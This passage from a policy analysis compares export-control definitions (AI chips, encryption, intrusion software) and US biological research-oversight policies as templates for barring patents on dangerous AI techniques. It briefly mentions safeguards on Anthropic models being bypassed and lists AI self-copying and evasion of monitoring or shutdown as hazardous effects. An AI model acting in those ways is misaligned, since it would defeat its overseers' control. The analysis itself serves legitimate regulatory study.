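Nobody had to comply with 4E091. The rule set a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the bureau's head told enforcement officials not to apply it. The entry remained in the regulations until November 2026.

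### Chips and remote access

Controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, outlasted the controls on software and weights. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the older restrictions on sales to China, Russia and parts of the Middle East stayed in force when the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. In January 2026 the bureau loosened its policy on China by agreeing to consider individual licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It had previously expected to refuse such applications.

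Until late 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that US export rules did not allow it to buy. The rules treated a chip in a Malaysian data centre as an export to Malaysia, regardless of who used it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

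A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The rule also covers later changes of use, and it counts the chips in linked data centres together so that an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a large cluster between buildings. It also formally removed 4E091.

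"Significant" has a number attached, 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

> TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
>
> 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the working speed in the European Commission's example, 760 H100s would take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than eight years to perform 10²⁶. The limit therefore allows a good deal of research but makes the largest training runs too slow to be useful. An operator can tell whether a customer exceeds the limit from the chip's data sheet and the number of chips.

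### From techniques to hardware

Over these eight years, the government largely shifted from controlling techniques to controlling hardware, although it never controlled many techniques. The 2018 list was only a request for comments, and 0D521 covered one kind of program. The list also included chipsets and cloud services, the two entries that grew into a large body of rules.

One reason is that few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They also cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Nobody could make a comparable count of the people who know how to train a network by reinforcement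 learning.

The other reason is that US export rules do not apply to published technical information, and they expressly exclude the contents of published patents and patent applications. Most important AI methods appear in a public paper within months, and sharing them then no longer requires a licence, whereas chips can still be controlled after information about them is published.

A patent exclusion could not take the same approach. Congress could hardly bar patents on faster chips while subsidizing their manufacture in America, and a general training method works on any of these chips. Export control also offers no tested list of the techniques a patent exclusion would cover, because a patented technique is by definition published and so falls under the publication rule.

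### Research restrictions in a draft treaty

The draft treaty on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations. Better algorithms would undermine that limit, so the draft also lists research that it restricts: improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, methods of training on scattered or consumer hardware, AI approaches beyond machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the treaty's international organisation would interpret these categories and revise them as the field changed.

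These categories are broad, and claim A clearly falls within the first. The draft is meant to stop the field from advancing, so it treats a method for training frontier models more cheaply as a danger in itself. The list is therefore unsuitable for a legislature that wants AI research to continue.

Even this treaty depends mostly on hardware. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, it is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities. It is also one of two that would monitor where researchers work, which suggests that a ban on research is intrusive to enforce when there is nothing physical to inspect.

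The most useful part of export control to copy is an expert body that revises the list, since 0D521 was out of date within a year. A patent exclusion would also need a rule for which version of the list applies. If the version in force on the filing date applied, a wholly new technique would usually escape exclusion, because nobody can describe a technique before it exists. If a later version applied, the body could read new applications during the eighteen months for which patent offices normally keep them secret, and add worrying techniques to the list. An applicant who expected this could withdraw before publication and keep the method as a trade secret. The government would have avoided rewarding or publishing the method, but every AI applicant would be unsure whether the rules would change after filing.

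### Broad names and narrow descriptions

The 2018 list and 0D521 failed in opposite ways, and simple arithmetic shows why a middle ground is hard to find. Suppose, using invented figures, that each feature in a description is present in 70% of the dangerous versions of a technique and 10% of harmless programs, independently of the other features. An entry with one feature covers 70% of the dangerous versions and 10% of the harmless programs. An entry that requires four features covers 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the dangerous versions and 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of the harmless programs.

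The narrow entry does well on those figures because over-inclusion falls much faster than coverage, but the calculation assumes that developers choose features without looking at the list. A developer who wants to avoid the control needs to drop only one of the four features, and will choose the one that is easiest to do without. In 0D521 that was probably the graphical interface, since a program can read marked samples from a file just as well. A narrow entry prevents deliberate avoidance only if every feature in it is essential to the danger, and few AI methods have four such features.

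Detailed descriptions create a problem in patent law that they do not create in export control. Officials base them on existing products, but a patent is available only for something new, so an application for exactly the listed technique would usually fail for lack of novelty anyway. The exclusion would matter only for improvements that kept every listed feature and added something. A different way of doing the same job, which is often the more valuable invention, would stay patentable.

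The sample claims come out as follows.

| Claim | The AI list of 2018 | 0D521 |
|---|---|---|
| A: selecting training examples | Inside, neural networks | Outside, needs no imagery |
| B: generating molecules | Probably inside, neural networks or reinforcement learning | Outside |
| C: finding software flaws | Inside, natural language processing | Outside |
| D: agents doing AI research | Probably inside, neural networks | Outside |

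The broad list covers all four claims for reasons unrelated to their hazards. It covers claim C because the claim uses a language model, and it would cover a program that drafts polite emails for the same reason. It would cover claim B even without the option to reward toxicity, and it would also cover an ordinary spam filter.

0D521 was never meant for these claims, so a fairer test would use a narrow entry written for one of them. Claim D suits this best because its steps come close to describing what people fear. The drafters could list agents that propose a change to a training method, write and run the code, measure the result and choose the next change, all "without human approval between steps". An applicant could avoid this entry by claiming agents that stop once a week so an engineer can approve the next thousand experiments as a batch. If the drafters deleted the words about approval,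 the entry would cover those agents, but it would also cover any assistant that tries out training settings for an engineer who checks each one.

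## Definitions of encryption and intrusion software

Export law's definitions of two other kinds of dangerous software are much older than its attempts to define AI techniques. Its rules on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, have used the same thresholds since at least 2001. Its definition of intrusion software, which is used to break into computers, dates from 2013, but no U.S. rule based on it took effect until 2022.

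### Encryption by function and key length

The main US entry for encryption, 5A002, follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. It covers "cryptography for data confidentiality", so it excludes programs that use similar mathematics only to check passwords or sign documents. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the entry covers products whose primary function is information security, as well as networking equipment and computers. It does not cover a car whose only strong encryption is in a built-in phone of a kind sold in shops to the general public.

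The entry applies only above a key length that depends on the type of encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* gives the current figures, which match those in a 2001 copy of the *Commerce Control List*.

| Type of encryption | What an attacker has to do | Entry applies above |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (one shared key) | Try every key | 56 bits |
| RSA | Factor a large number | 512 bits |
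| Diffie–Hellman | Compute a discrete logarithm | 512 bits |
| Elliptic curve | Compute a discrete logarithm on a curve | 112 bits |

A 56-bit symmetric key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2×10¹⁶, possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try all of them in about nine days. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many values, and the same machine would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. Breaking a 112-bit elliptic-curve key takes similar work to breaking a 56-bit symmetric key, because the best general attack takes about the square root of 2¹¹² steps, or 2⁵⁶. RSA needs longer keys because factoring is much faster than trying every key. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999.

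Key length worked as a legal threshold because an engineer chooses it when designing a product, and anyone with the design can check it. It also tracked whether an intelligence agency could read the messages, which was what officials cared about. Nobody has established a similar link between training compute and hazard.

Key length is a limited measure of encryption strength. A badly designed cipher can be weak despite a long key, and the attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK halved the strength of its keys without shortening them. Encryption based on new mathematics may also need a different criterion. When the United States added encryption meant to resist quantum computers to the entry in 2019, it named the underlying mathematical problems and set no minimum key length.

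### How ordinary products passed the limit

Until 1996, most commercial encryption was on the State Department's munitions list, along with tanks and missiles. That November, President Clinton ordered it moved to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could then export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily but needed permission for stronger ones, so browser makers sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. A code-breaking machine built in 1998 could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds.

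Online banking and shopping made strong encryption an ordinary feature. In 2001 the US government adopted a new encryption standard for its own use, AES, with keys of at least 128 bits. Officials kept the 56-bit threshold but widened its exceptions. One exception covers mass-market products, roughly those that anyone can buy and install without much help and whose encryption the user cannot easily change. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it in 2002 to products with keys longer than 64 bits. The export rules also generally exclude published source code, although its authors must notify the government if it uses non-standard cryptography. Nearly every phone and laptop now uses keys longer than 56 bits, but the exceptions free most of them from licensing.

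A patent exclusion could not rely on the exceptions for mass-market products or published methods. Whether a product is mass-market depends on how a company sells it, and there may be no product yet when the inventor applies for a patent. Patents are published, so an exemption for published methods would cover every patented method.

Key length would also have been little use to a patent examiner. In 1983, when the State Department treated encryption products as munitions, the US patent office granted the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a patent on RSA. The main claim describes a number made by multiplying two primes but does not give its length, so it covered classroom exercises with two-digit primes as well as keys that no government could break. An exporter's product supports particular key lengths, but the patent covered every length, as claim A covers training runs of every size.

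### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint, into encryption with a little extra code. The export rules largely did not restrict hash functions, but the State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export Snuffle. Putting it on the internet would have counted as export.

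In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein, holding that the licensing system for encryption exports was an unlawful prior restraint on speech because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court to review their refusals. The Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The panel's ruling is therefore not binding precedent.

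Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code but would need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court allowed the government to regulate that effect if it has a substantial reason and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The export rules had since changed, so the judges sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules without deciding whether the old ones were valid.

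These rulings are less of an obstacle to a patent exclusion than to a licensing rule. Bernstein and Junger needed permission to publish, but an inventor who is refused a patent can still publish.

### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

Companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team sold governments software for secretly reading people's phones and computers. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control this trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out their definition. Software is "intrusion software" if it meets both of these conditions:

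- its maker "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures;
- it extracts data, changes data, or alters the normal running of a program so that the program will carry out instructions from outside.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to its own area of the computer. Phone spyware that hides from antivirus programs and copies messages meets both conditions. The definition expressly excludes copy-protection software, programs for tracing lost equipment, and debuggers, which programmers use to find errors.

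The Wassenaar control list covers systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical information needed to develop intrusion software. It does not cover intrusion software itself. Slides by the Wassenaar Arrangement give two reasons for this, that each instance is different and that taking any infected device abroad could become an export violation. The digital-rights group Access Now uses FinFisher and Hacking Team as examples. The program that either company's customer planted on a target's phone needed no licence under these entries, but the program for managing it did.

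### The 2015 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed applying these controls to exports to every country except Canada. It acknowledged that they would cover penetration-testing products, which security firms use to attack their clients' networks and find weaknesses. They would also cover proprietary research on software flaws. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for anything with "zero-day exploit capabilities", meaning the ability to use a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

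Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds such a flaw in a German company's software. To show that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit (a program or input that takes advantage of it) and explains how she made it. The exploit is intrusion software and needs no licence, but the explanation is information for developing intrusion software. Under the proposal, she might therefore need a licence to send the explanation to the company that has to repair the flaw. Discussing it with a foreign colleague in Ohio could also count as an export.

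The bureau received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many objected that the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technical information could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences. The wording came from an international agreement, so the bureau could not fix it alone, and the US government went back to the other countries to renegotiate it.

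### The 2017 changes and the US rule

The Wassenaar countries agreed to three changes in December 2017. They narrowed "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it to "command and control". They exempted products limited to basic software updates, as well as technical information exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The last exemption allows a researcher in Ohio to explain her exploit to a German company that is responsible for repairing the flaw.

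The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception in the rule, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), exempts most sales of intrusion tools from licensing. The bureau's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) shows how much the licensing requirements depend on the buyer. For the same penetration-testing tool, the requirements are roughly as follows.

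| Recipient and use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Private company in Britain | No |
| Privately owned bank in China | No |
| Other private company in China, to repair a flaw | No |
| Other private company in China, for general training | Yes |
| Chinese government agency | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | Yes |
| Anyone, if the seller has reason to know of a planned unauthorised break-in | Yes |

The exception probably removes most of the burden that companies feared. In 2020, exporters made 980 shipments under older list entries that the final rule of May 2022 amended (Federal Register, 2022). Of these, 120 went to countries where the exporter would now have to apply for a licence.

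In the same final rule, the bureau also added the limit on unauthorised break-ins to the separate licence exception for encryption software. Software with strong encryption usually belongs in the encryption entry, so a seller could otherwise have avoided the limit by adding encryption to an intrusion tool.

Another gap comes from the decision not to control intrusion software itself. According to the bureau's answers, a program that meets the definition of intrusion software and also commands or delivers other intrusion software counts only as intrusion software. It therefore falls outside these entries, although a military version may need a licence as a weapon. A tool that hides itself on a victim's computer and then installs more spyware may be easier to export than a plain control panel for the same spyware.

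### Developments since 2022

The 2022 final rule seems to be the latest major US change to the intrusion entries. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* include changes that its members agreed in December 2025, but every member must agree to any new entry. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Russia has used its veto to block updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that several European countries have adopted their own lists. The arms-control institute SIPRI (2026) notes that the European Union had already expanded on the Wassenaar standards in its own law. Governments also use what SIPRI calls "catch-all controls", which require a licence for unlisted products that a buyer is likely to misuse.

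In June 2026 the US government briefly applied export controls to AI models that could write exploits. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

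Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department did this by a letter to one company and did not classify the models under any list entry. The intrusion entry would have fit poorly, because Anthropic could argue that it had not "specially designed" a general-purpose model to generate exploits, and the bureau states in its own answers that running a penetration-testing program from an American server is not an export. The department avoided having to write a definition by naming two products, but a patent exclusion has to cover inventions that nobody has named yet.

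### What an examiner could apply

Some of the exceptions in the intrusion rules would work in a patent office. An examiner can usually recognise a debugger from its description, without knowing who will use it. An AI exclusion could similarly exempt named kinds of safety tool, such as a classifier that blocks requests about nerve agents. But the exceptions for defensive work depend, in the bureau's words, on "the end use and the end user". To decide whether an exception covers a training course, for example, officials ask who is receiving the training, why, what the trainer is releasing and what the trainees will do with it. Of these details, a patent application includes only what the inventor is releasing.

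A patent exclusion could also be revised regularly, but mistakes in its wording would do more harm. The Wassenaar countries took four years to correct their definition of intrusion software, and American researchers suffered little because the US Bureau of Industry and Security had not yet put it into force. An exporter refused a licence because of bad wording can apply again once the wording is corrected, but an inventor refused a patent usually cannot. By then the patent office will often have published the first application, and under US law an inventor's own publication counts as prior art against a new application filed more than a year later.

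### Claim C under the intrusion definition

Congress could bar patents on systems "specially designed or modified" to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. This exclusion would apply to Claim C's system only if the system generates intrusion software, which depends on the inputs it finds. The system does not command or deliver anything to another person's device, because it tests its inputs on an isolated copy. It is also not intrusion software itself, because it does not need to evade antivirus programs or defeat the protections on its own computer.

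| Successful input | Defeats a protective countermeasure? | Takes or changes data, or runs outside instructions? | Intrusion software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaged picture file that crashes the program | No | No | No |
| A web request that returns another customer's records because the program never checks permission | No | Yes | No |
| A document that escapes a sandbox and runs an attacker's code | Yes | Yes | Probably |

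The web request could do as much damage as the document if the records were medical files, but the definition does not cover it because the attacker had no protection of the listed kind to defeat. The answer for the document is only "probably" because the examiner would also have to decide whether an input counts as software. There is a good case for counting a document that carries executable code, but not an overlong name typed into a form.

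The applicant could also dispute the words "specially designed" by arguing that the system's purpose is to find flaws and that exploits are a by-product. But step (d) requires the system to report each input that succeeds, so producing working inputs is part of the design. The bureau's treatment of penetration-testing products in 2015 suggests that officials would accept this counterargument if the system regularly produced inputs like the document.

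A licensing officer could settle much of this by asking the exporter what its product does, but Claim C covers every version, from one that only crashes picture viewers to one that escapes sandboxes. If one version that generates intrusion software were enough to exclude the claim, the exclusion would cover a valuable way for software firms to test their own products. If the examiner had to show that most versions generate intrusion software, the applicant would probably win, because the claim doesn't specify the security rule or the language model.

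The 2017 exemption for vulnerability disclosure would not help the applicant, because it covers technical information and claim C describes a system. In export control, the ACE exception can cover such a system, depending on the buyer. Congress could instead limit the patent exclusion to unauthorised break-ins and require the claim to include the words "with the authorisation of the target program's owner". An applicant would lose little by adding them, because the likely licensees are companies testing their own software. Everyone in the field would then add the same words, as Judge Miller expected would happen with a "peaceful purpose" limit on fusion patents.

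## Experiment categories in life-sciences oversight

US policy on biological research uses function-based categories, which define dangerous work by its likely effect, such as making a microbe spread more easily, regardless of method. Export definitions of software mostly describe finished products, but a committee reviewing research has to judge an experiment before anyone knows the result. A patent examiner faces a similar problem when nobody has built the invention. The biology policies determine which experiments the federal government will fund and on what conditions, and do not govern patents.

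### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The first of these policies dates from March 2012, the year in which two teams published experiments showing that laboratory changes could make a dangerous bird flu spread between mammals. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to work with any of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and botulinum toxin. The work also had to be research that "produces, aims to produce, or is reasonably anticipated to produce" one of seven effects:

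1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine "without clinical or agricultural justification";
3. helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population more susceptible to it;
7. re-creating a listed agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Officials then asked whether somebody could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat. If so, the work was "dual use research of concern".

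The list of agents ruled out most research. A researcher could check it in seconds, and only the few laboratories that worked with a listed agent had to predict the effects of their experiments. In 2013 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for comments on a plan to make universities review such work themselves. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) reports that 11 of the 18 comments on widening the scope preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one. One comment suggested dropping the list of agents and keeping only the seven effects. The government kept both because many institutions had never done such reviews, and it wanted them to start with a "well-defined subset" of research.

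### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set up two categories of research. Category 1 had nine effects and a much longer list of agents than earlier U.S. policy. Category 2 had no list and covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic, including any that an experiment might make capable of causing one.

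The 2024 policy also defined "reasonably anticipated" to mean that relevant experts would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but an outcome that is "technically possible, but highly unlikely" does not count.

This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger trait, and the term covers much research that is not high risk (Center for Health Security, 2025). The order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and "clearly define the scope of covered research". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service,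 *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 18 June it gave institutions until the end of the month to find and report any dangerous gain-of-function projects (Elliott, 2025).

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and remains in force as of December 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work on harmful organisms and toxins if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects of 2012, but the policy drops the list of agents, as that one comment had suggested.

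| Policy | Agents | Effects | Likelihood needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 named | 7 | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined | Review |
| 2024, Category 1 | Longer list | 9 | "Reasonably anticipated", defined | Review |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any with pandemic potential | 4 | "Reasonably anticipated", defined | Stricter review |
| 2026, dangerous | Any harmful agent | 7 | "Substantial risk" | No federal funding |
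| 2026, potentially dangerous | Any harmful agent | 7 | "Could potentially result" | Independent review |

Agencies had to set up the new system's independent review body by 18 October and issue guidance by 17 November, but they do not seem to have announced either. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until both exist.

### How an institution decides

Suppose a university team wants federal money to study why some strains of a cattle bacterium survive a common antibiotic. The team plans to compare strains from different farms without altering them.

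The lead scientist first checks whether the policy covers the agent. In 2012, the policy would have covered the bacterium only if it was one of the 15 listed agents. It now covers the bacterium because the 2026 definition includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food.

The scientist then has to judge whether the experiment would produce a listed outcome and attest to the answer in writing. Comparing existing strains gives none of them new resistance, so the scientist can reasonably answer no. If the team planned to breed resistant strains instead, it would be seeking a listed outcome. The remaining question would be whether a resistant cattle bacterium could have serious consequences for society. Under the policy, those consequences can include trade losses in an important farm product.

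If the project might qualify, the scientist and a university committee of at least five members weigh its risks and benefits before the scientist applies for funding. The funding agency then checks the project itself. If it wants to fund the work, the university sends a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the dangerous outcomes, and the independent body has about 90 days to make a recommendation. If the project is funded, the committee reviews it at least once a year.

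Suppose that a year into the original study, one culture survives a second drug. The definition also covers research that "achieves" a listed outcome, even if nobody sought it. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to the loss of federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

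### How consistently reviewers apply the standard

From 2017 the health department used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" to decide which proposals on enhanced pandemic pathogens needed a special review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) warned of "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". The department had reviewed only three proposals in about five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. That could mean such research is rare, or that agencies read the phrase narrowly. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had not adopted standard terms by December 2025.

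The auditors criticised the wording but did not measure how often reviewers disagreed. Nobody seems to have given the same proposals to several committees and compared their answers.

The 2024 definition helped, but it did not quantify a "non-trivial" likelihood. One committee might call a 3% chance non-trivial, while another might call it highly unlikely. The 2026 policy reuses the wording to define "has the potential", but its funding ban depends on "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. Its independent body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' negative answers each year, and those audits could produce the first real figures on disagreement.

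### Too narrow with a list, too vague without one

A list of hazardous research can be incomplete. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, shows that officials acknowledged under the older policies that research outside the listed scope might also be of concern. Adding a new pathogen to a list can also do harm. GAO looked at a related list of agents that laboratories may hold only under federal supervision. Officials said that adding the virus that causes COVID-19 would have burdened the clinics testing and treating patients with inspections and reports. By law, officials could waive those requirements for at most 60 days in an emergency.

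Tuberculosis shows what can happen without a list of agents. The 2024 policy expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium out of its Category 1 agents, but the 2025 order did not rely on that list. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), about half of the 40 projects suspended under the order concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The same report says that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter rules, thought the 2026 policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, and that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, saw it as meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

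The government defends the change in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on the grounds that one clear standard now replaces several "complex and subjective policies". Microbiologists do have only one policy to read, but all of them must now make a forecast that most didn't have to make under the list.

### An AI counterpart

Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research, including AI work and software that designs new biological agents, stays eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that an interagency group will monitor the computational work.

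A legislature could still borrow the structure. An invented exclusion might read:

> No patent may issue if (1) the claim names a listed kind of AI system; (2) on the filing date, experts would have reasonably anticipated that using the invention would produce a listed effect; and (3) someone could misapply the result, with little or no modification, to cause serious and widespread harm.

Most of the effects could follow the biological ones.

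| Listed AI effect | Closest biological effect |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research, with the system choosing how to change the way models learn | None |
| Making a system better at breaking into software | More harmful agent |
| Making mass-casualty weapons easier to design or build | More harmful agent |
| Helping a system copy itself to other computers | Easier to spread |
| Helping a system evade monitoring or shutdown | Escaping detection |
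| Removing safeguards against any of these | Resisting treatment |

A list of models that have done dangerously well in capability tests is the obvious substitute for the list of agents, but would work less well because developers replace their models within months and patent claims seldom name a particular model. The anthrax bacterium is much the same organism as it was in 2012, and a laboratory has to work with a particular microbe.

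A list of kinds of AI system would last longer. It might include general-purpose language models, agents that write and run code, and systems that design molecules or biological sequences. An examiner could find these in a claim, but the list would narrow the field much less than the list of 15 agents did. Many new software products contain a language model, while most microbiologists never handle Ebola. An applicant could also avoid the list by writing "neural network" instead of "language model", which would make the claim broader.

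The "reasonably anticipated" standard is more likely to cover a surprising invention than a test modelled on obviousness is, because it requires only that experts gave the dangerous effect a non-trivial chance of occurring.

The low standard would also produce many mistaken refusals. If examiners refused every application with at least a 5% chance of a listed effect, then even with perfect estimates, 19 out of 20 applications right at 5% would never have produced the effect. In the 2012 and 2024 policies, a false alarm led to a review, after which the work could usually go ahead, perhaps with changes. Under the patent exclusion, the inventor would lose the patent. Congress could require a "substantial risk" for refusal, as the 2026 policy does for its funding ban, but would then have to define the term.

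### Why a committee is better placed than an examiner

A university committee can correct an early mistake because it reviews the project again. The 2012 policy required agencies to read progress reports as well as proposals, and to count the worrying projects they found in each. If the cattle study changes direction, the committee can stop it, change the experiments or ask for better containment. It can also question scientists whose funding depends on honest answers.

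An examiner may exchange letters with an applicant for a couple of years, but the applicant cannot add new technical matter after filing, so the examiner keeps judging the same description. Once the patent issues, the examiner receives no progress reports. The examiner also cannot offer the equivalent of a safer experimental design, because narrowing a claim changes what the owner can stop others from doing but does not change the published method.

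A committee judges one project, with a known microbe and laboratory. For claim D, the examiner would have to forecast the effects of every project that anyone might run using the claimed technique over twenty years.

### The four claims under an effects test

| Claim | Names a listed system? | Listed effect reasonably anticipated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: selecting training examples | No | Possibly, in a large model | Patentable |
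| B: generating molecules | Yes | Yes, weapons design | Probably excluded |
| C: finding software flaws | Yes | Yes, breaking into software | Probably excluded |
| D: agents doing AI research | Yes | Yes, automating AI research | Excluded if serious harm is plausible |

Claim A avoids the exclusion only because of the list. If Congress dropped the list, as the government did for biology in 2026, an examiner would have to ask whether cheaper training might help someone build a better hacking model. Experts could hardly call that highly unlikely, so the exclusion would cover almost every general improvement in training.

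For claim B, the examiner could cite the 40,000 molecules that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' reversed program proposed. As under a capability test, the claim would still be excluded if the applicant deleted the option to reward toxicity, and the exclusion would also cover ordinary drug-discovery software.

Claim C's effect is just as easy to anticipate, because language models already find and exploit real flaws. Under the 2012 policy, an effect on immunity counted only if it was "without clinical or agricultural justification", a useful qualifier that the 2026 drafters left out. If the AI list covered break-in tools only "without a defensive justification", claim C would probably survive, because software firms need working exploits to confirm and repair flaws. But the examiner would have to accept the applicant's account of who would use the system.

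Claim D recites the listed effect in its steps, so the decision depends on the harm. A funding agency could approve a university's project to improve its spam filter and refuse a leading AI company's project that uses the same agents. But a patent examiner must grant or refuse a single claim that covers both projects.

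## Drafting claims around an exclusion

So far the four sample claims have stayed the same while the definitions changed. A real applicant would read the exclusion first and word the claims to avoid it. Software inventors have done this for fifty years, because US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas and European law excludes computer programs "as such" from patenting.

Vague drafting to avoid scrutiny is older than software. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone application "Improvement in Telegraphy". *An Old Trick in the Patent Book* (Crouch, 2026) recounts the US government's later allegation that Bell chose vague terms to keep the examiner from searching for earlier work on transmitting speech. Bell received the patent three weeks after filing, and it survived.

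### From *Benson* to *Alice*

In *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972), the Supreme Court refused a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary format to another. The claim was not limited to any application or special machine, so a patent would have covered every use of the method, in any field. Just Security's *Changing the Story* points out that a teacher who worked through the steps on a blackboard would have infringed the patent.

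Applicants responded by ending their claims with a practical step. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the Court rejected one such claim, a method of using a formula to update alarm limits in a chemical process, and warned that a competent draftsman could attach a closing step to almost any formula. But in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), it accepted a method of curing rubber in which a computer repeatedly measured the temperature in the mould, recalculated the curing time with a well-known equation and opened the press at the right moment. Lawyers learned to present a program as part of a machine or an industrial process.

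Patent drafters also learned to claim programs as objects. In 1995 the patent office dropped its objection to an IBM claim for a program stored on a floppy disk, and claims to "a storage medium containing instructions" became routine. These claims also have a commercial advantage, because a company that sells software on a disk infringes them directly, whereas only someone who runs the program directly infringes a method claim.

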